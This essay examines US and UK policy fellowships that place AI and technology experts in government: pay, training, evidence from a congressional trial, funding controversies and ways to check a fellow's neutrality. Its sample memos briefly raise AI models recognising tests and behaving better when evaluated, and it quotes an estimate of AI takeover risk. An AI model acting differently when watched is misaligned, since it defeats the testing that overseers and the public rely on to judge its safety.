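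According to Horizon's announcement for 2027, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), applicants choose one of three tracks: the executive branch, Congress or a think tank. They answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and do a short paid work test. They don't need policy experience. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

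Training runs from January to March. It is part-time and online, so fellows can keep their jobs, and it ends with a weekend in Washington. In April and May, fellows decide which offices to approach, while Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive several offers, and nearly all find a placement. They usually start in the summer.

| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | First term | Where they can work |
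|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks |
| Fellow | At least 3 years, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Any track |
| Senior fellow | At least 12 years | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Any track |

Each fellow also gets $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Horizon pays all of this, and the host organisation directs and supervises the work. Fellows may be able to renew for a second term, and Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that they could spend it at a different host organisation, for example by moving from a think tank to Congress.

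Most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 in 2023. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon shouldn't pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. Base pay for the middle level has since risen by 24%. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy or government, but "policy" can include think tanks, so the figure doesn't show how many accepted a government salary.

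By early 2026, the Horizon fellowship had helped more than 100 experts into jobs at think tanks, in Congress and in federal agencies, according to *Senior Program Associate*, a Horizon job advertisement. That summer, Horizon also recruited for the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Opportunity Desk reported would place experienced people as soon as possible in executive branch offices that work on AI security. Someone who applied for the ordinary fellowship at the same time would wait about a year to start.

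### TechCongress and the British routes

TechCongress places fellows only in Congress, with equal numbers in Democratic and Republican offices. Its 16 fellows for 2026 arrived in January for three weeks of orientation and then interviewed with offices (TechCongress, 2026). Fellows work on AI, privacy, online safety, cybersecurity and government websites, and most of this work has little to do with catastrophic risk.

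TechCongress' *the Congressional innovation Fellowship* lists the terms for 2027. Fellows serve from January to October, report to a senior member of the office's staff, and may write legislation or prepare hearings. They receive $6,500 a month, equivalent to $78,000 a year. Horizon pays $130,000 to some people with similar experience, so the two programmes may attract different applicants even when they place fellows in the same building.

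TechCongress has placed more than 130 fellows, and 35 of them, roughly a quarter, became congressional staff. This share isn't directly comparable to Horizon's 90%, because TechCongress counts only jobs in Congress.

In a 2018 evaluation of TechCongress, David Shorr found that seven in ten decisions to take a fellow were decided by the member's committee assignments. A senator on the Commerce Committee has to read technology bills regardless of what donors think of AI, so the finding supports the programmes' claim that they meet a real demand. It also means that fellows tend to work for the members who are writing those bills.

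Britain relies more on secondments and direct recruitment. A seconded adviser stays employed by a university, company or charity but works under the direction of a government department. Either side may pay. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology also takes doctoral students for about three months, and many of them write a four-page briefing for MPs and peers, which is excellent practice for people used to writing long papers.

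The AI Security Institute recruits technical experts as civil servants, and it has advertised posts at up to about £145,000, far more than most civil servants earn. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. The government pays the institute's staff, which avoids questions about outside funding of their salaries. Recruits must also follow the Civil Service Code, which requires them to be objective and impartial, though they may still arrive with strong opinions about AI, as fellows do.

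### Learning to write the memo

Horizon teaches its fellows how the federal government works, how to analyse a policy and how to write a memo. It also runs a free career guide, emergingtechpolicy.org, which more than 150,000 people had used by early 2026. TechCongress gives its fellows a standard memo to analyse, along with samples. It teaches them that staff use memos to summarise an issue for a member of Congress and recommend a response based on the evidence.

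The forum guide *Effectively communicating with DC policymakers* tells people outside government to put the action they want first, much as officials do. It also advises them to send the memo with their meeting request, so that they can use the meeting to answer questions.

Suppose a new fellow with a forum background has to advise a member on a testing bill. The first draft might begin like this:

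> I'm about 70% confident that models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. This is a crux for me on whether outside testing works at all.

After training, the fellow might write:

> You should ask the sponsors to give outside testers a company's records of how its models behave in ordinary use, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

The fellow's brief omits the 70% estimate, as an outside group's would. But if the member asks how sure the fellow is, the fellow can say "about 70%" and explain why. An outside author has to guess in advance which doubts to include, while a fellow can leave most of them out and wait for the question. Placements can therefore preserve more of a long argument than a short paper can, as long as the member asks.

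### A trial with 96 congressional offices

The best evidence on whether access to experts affects what legislators do comes from child and family policy. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which a team randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. The team asked staff in one group what they needed to know, matched them with suitable researchers and arranged meetings, some of which led to factsheets, briefings or comments on draft bills. Offices in the control group received research that was already public.

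In the other half of the experiment, which people often overlook, the team randomly assigned 226 researchers to either a standard course or training and help with meeting congressional staff. Over the following months, researchers on the standard course became less involved with policymakers, while those who had help kept up their involvement and learned more about the rules on lobbying.

Staff in the offices that met researchers rated research 7% higher as a way to understand issues, but not significantly higher as a direct basis for policy or as support for a position they already held.

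Over six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which referred to research in some way. In the result that gets the most attention, Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the offices in the first group introduced at least one such bill, but they don't make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. Their other percentages fit a total of 92 offices, of which 60 introduced such a bill. If the groups were the same size, the split was about 35 offices to 25 if the figure means percentage points, or 33 to 27 if it means a relative increase. In a simple comparison, chance could easily produce the smaller difference but would seldom produce the larger one.

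The measure was also loose, since a bill could count if it cited a study or only called for one. The trial can't show whether the bills were better, and the team was not trying to get more of them passed.

In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (2023), Crowley and Scott look more closely at the research terms in bills on subjects such as juvenile justice. They argue that the quality of these terms matters as well as their presence, and they distinguish bills that name a type of study, such as a randomised trial. In the main result of the experiment with congressional offices, all references to research count equally.

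A fellow also works in the office every day for months, whereas Crowley's team tested brokered meetings with outsiders. A fellow might have a much larger effect, for better or worse, but there seems to be no comparable trial of fellows. TechCongress would need three years to place one in each of 48 offices, half the number in Crowley's trial.

### Politico follows the money

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* drew wide attention to Horizon. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had chosen three senators to lead on AI legislation with him, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. Politico traced the fellows' salaries to Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder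 Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He thought fellows shouldn't work on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was more worried that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and lost privacy, and that licensing would protect the largest AI companies from competition.

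Open Philanthropy's spokesman answered that strict rules for the most advanced models would cost the leading companies the most and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz said he would give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work. If he does, he has little financial motive, but Raji's objection still applies, because a donor who sincerely believes that extinction is the main danger could distract Congress just as much.

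Horizon replied that it doesn't pursue particular policies, send fellows to particular offices or select them for their views on long-term risk. However, Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said candidates didn't need any particular worldview. People can be interested in a risk without thinking it is large, but they rarely plan a career around one they consider small.

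Senators' offices mostly gave the same answer as Horizon. Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said senior aides supervised the fellow and the senator decided policy. Todd Young's said his office's fellow worked on biotechnology and had little to do with AI.

Politico's evidence that fellows shaped AI bills was weaker than its headline suggests. It cited an Open Philanthropy web page saying fellows would help draft legislation, and photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate meeting on AI, which show only that fellows had access. Its most detailed example of someone promoting a policy was Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, who said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final. The article doesn't describe a Horizon fellow doing anything similar.

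The objection that has lasted best came from David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, who wanted full disclosure of where fellows come from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only appeared independent.

Horizon's main answer is that it has many donors and doesn't take direction from them. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to get a specific policy adopted. It accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs. But when Politico asked what share of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot didn't answer.

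Tax records now show who provided some of Horizon's funding. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. The donors of another 46% aren't public, because the money came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose public filings don't have to name them. Open Philanthropy has made some of its own grants through the Silicon Valley foundation, so 39% is probably a minimum.

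Horizon can also point to its range of partners. Its early donors included the family fund of Joe Lonsdale, a conservative technology investor. Its fellows have worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and it has run joint events with a centre at Texas A&M's Bush School, named after a Republican president. These connections are good evidence that people with different politics find the fellows useful, but weaker evidence that the fellows disagree with each other about AI.

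### NIST and the campaign against effective altruism

A similar dispute arose in 2024 over an appointee whom the government itself would pay. NIST, the US standards agency, was setting up an AI safety institute, and the Commerce Department planned to give a senior post there to Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings. In March, VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign because they feared Christiano's links to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity.

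The department appointed Christiano in April anyway. Few people disputed his technical ability, but he had said on a podcast the year before that there was a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. Reporters quoted the figure when he got the job. Someone who posts a p(doom) on a forum may be writing only for other users, but colleagues in government will read it too. NIST's staff have to produce measurements that companies and foreign governments trust, so even appearing to have a settled view could do more harm there than in a senator's office, where everyone works for a politician.

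The *Washington Examiner* later reported on the links between effective altruism and government for conservative readers. By September 2026, the Trump administration was openly attacking effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Pete Hegseth, the department's head, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military to submit.

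*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes this as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it led to laws. The label was a convenient target, partly because about 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey were left-leaning. The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public, since 63% of Americans in a recent poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

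However, public opinion does little to help a fellow whose boss agrees with Hegseth. In July, Horizon had listed the Department of War among the places where its alumni worked and was recruiting for other executive branch offices. The officials' quoted remarks were not about Horizon, and many of its fellows may have no connection with effective altruism. But an office that wants to avoid trouble could turn down a good candidate because of who funded the training.

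TechCongress is better protected against this because it divides its fellows equally between the parties, so it has fellows with both whichever one controls Congress. An executive branch placement depends on a single administration, whose officials can end it if they come to distrust the programme.

### Judging a placement

Readers of a campaign group's brief can see who sent it and allow for the group's views. A fellow's memo looks like any other staff memo, particularly if the fellow has learned to write well. Training that fixes a fellow's style therefore also makes any lack of neutrality harder to notice.

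Leaving fellows free of direction only partly limits a funder's influence. If a funder pays for 20 AI experts and no housing experts, the offices will get more memos about AI, even if the funder never tells the fellows what to write and every memo is honest and competent. An office can compensate by also taking advice from people who didn't come through the fellowships, including critics such as Raji.

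Disclosure is the easiest thing to check. The member and the fellow's colleagues should know who pays the salary, where that organisation gets its money, and where the fellow worked before. A line on a website isn't enough when a particular decision affects the funder. Suppose a fellow is advising on a bill that would license only for-profit testers, and a foundation that helps pay the fellow's salary also supports a nonprofit tester. The fellow could put this at the top of the memo:

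> One of the foundations behind my fellowship also funds a tester that this bill would exclude. I recommend letting nonprofits apply. Please ask the committee's lawyers to check my reasoning before you decide.

This resembles an epistemic status, but it also tells the reader what to do about the possible bias. Stretton would go further and take the fellow off the subject. That is reasonable for a clause that affects one grant recipient, but taking the fellow off AI policy as a whole would lose the office the help it brought the fellow in to provide.

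It also matters who sets a fellow's work. Horizon and TechCongress both leave this to the host, and an official can check by asking what the fellow did last month. One of Horizon's first fellows helped to run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks, a good sign because the department clearly used the fellow for its own priorities. It would be a bad sign if a fellow worked only on the funder's favourite bill or regularly sent the funder drafts for comment.

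The host should be able to end the placement at any time. The programme should be able to stop a fellow's pay over misconduct, but not over a memo its donors dislike. The official should also ask who decides on a second term, since a fellow who needs the programme's approval to stay on may be careful about what they write. A fellow who hopes for a job at a think tank with the same donors may be careful for the same reason, and no contract can fully prevent that.

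Skaggs's comparison suggests a final check. An official who is happy to take a fellow from an AI safety funder can imagine the same offer, on the same terms, from a foundation close to Meta. If the official would refuse that fellow, or want a second opinion on every memo they wrote, the terms aren't strict enough for either fellow.
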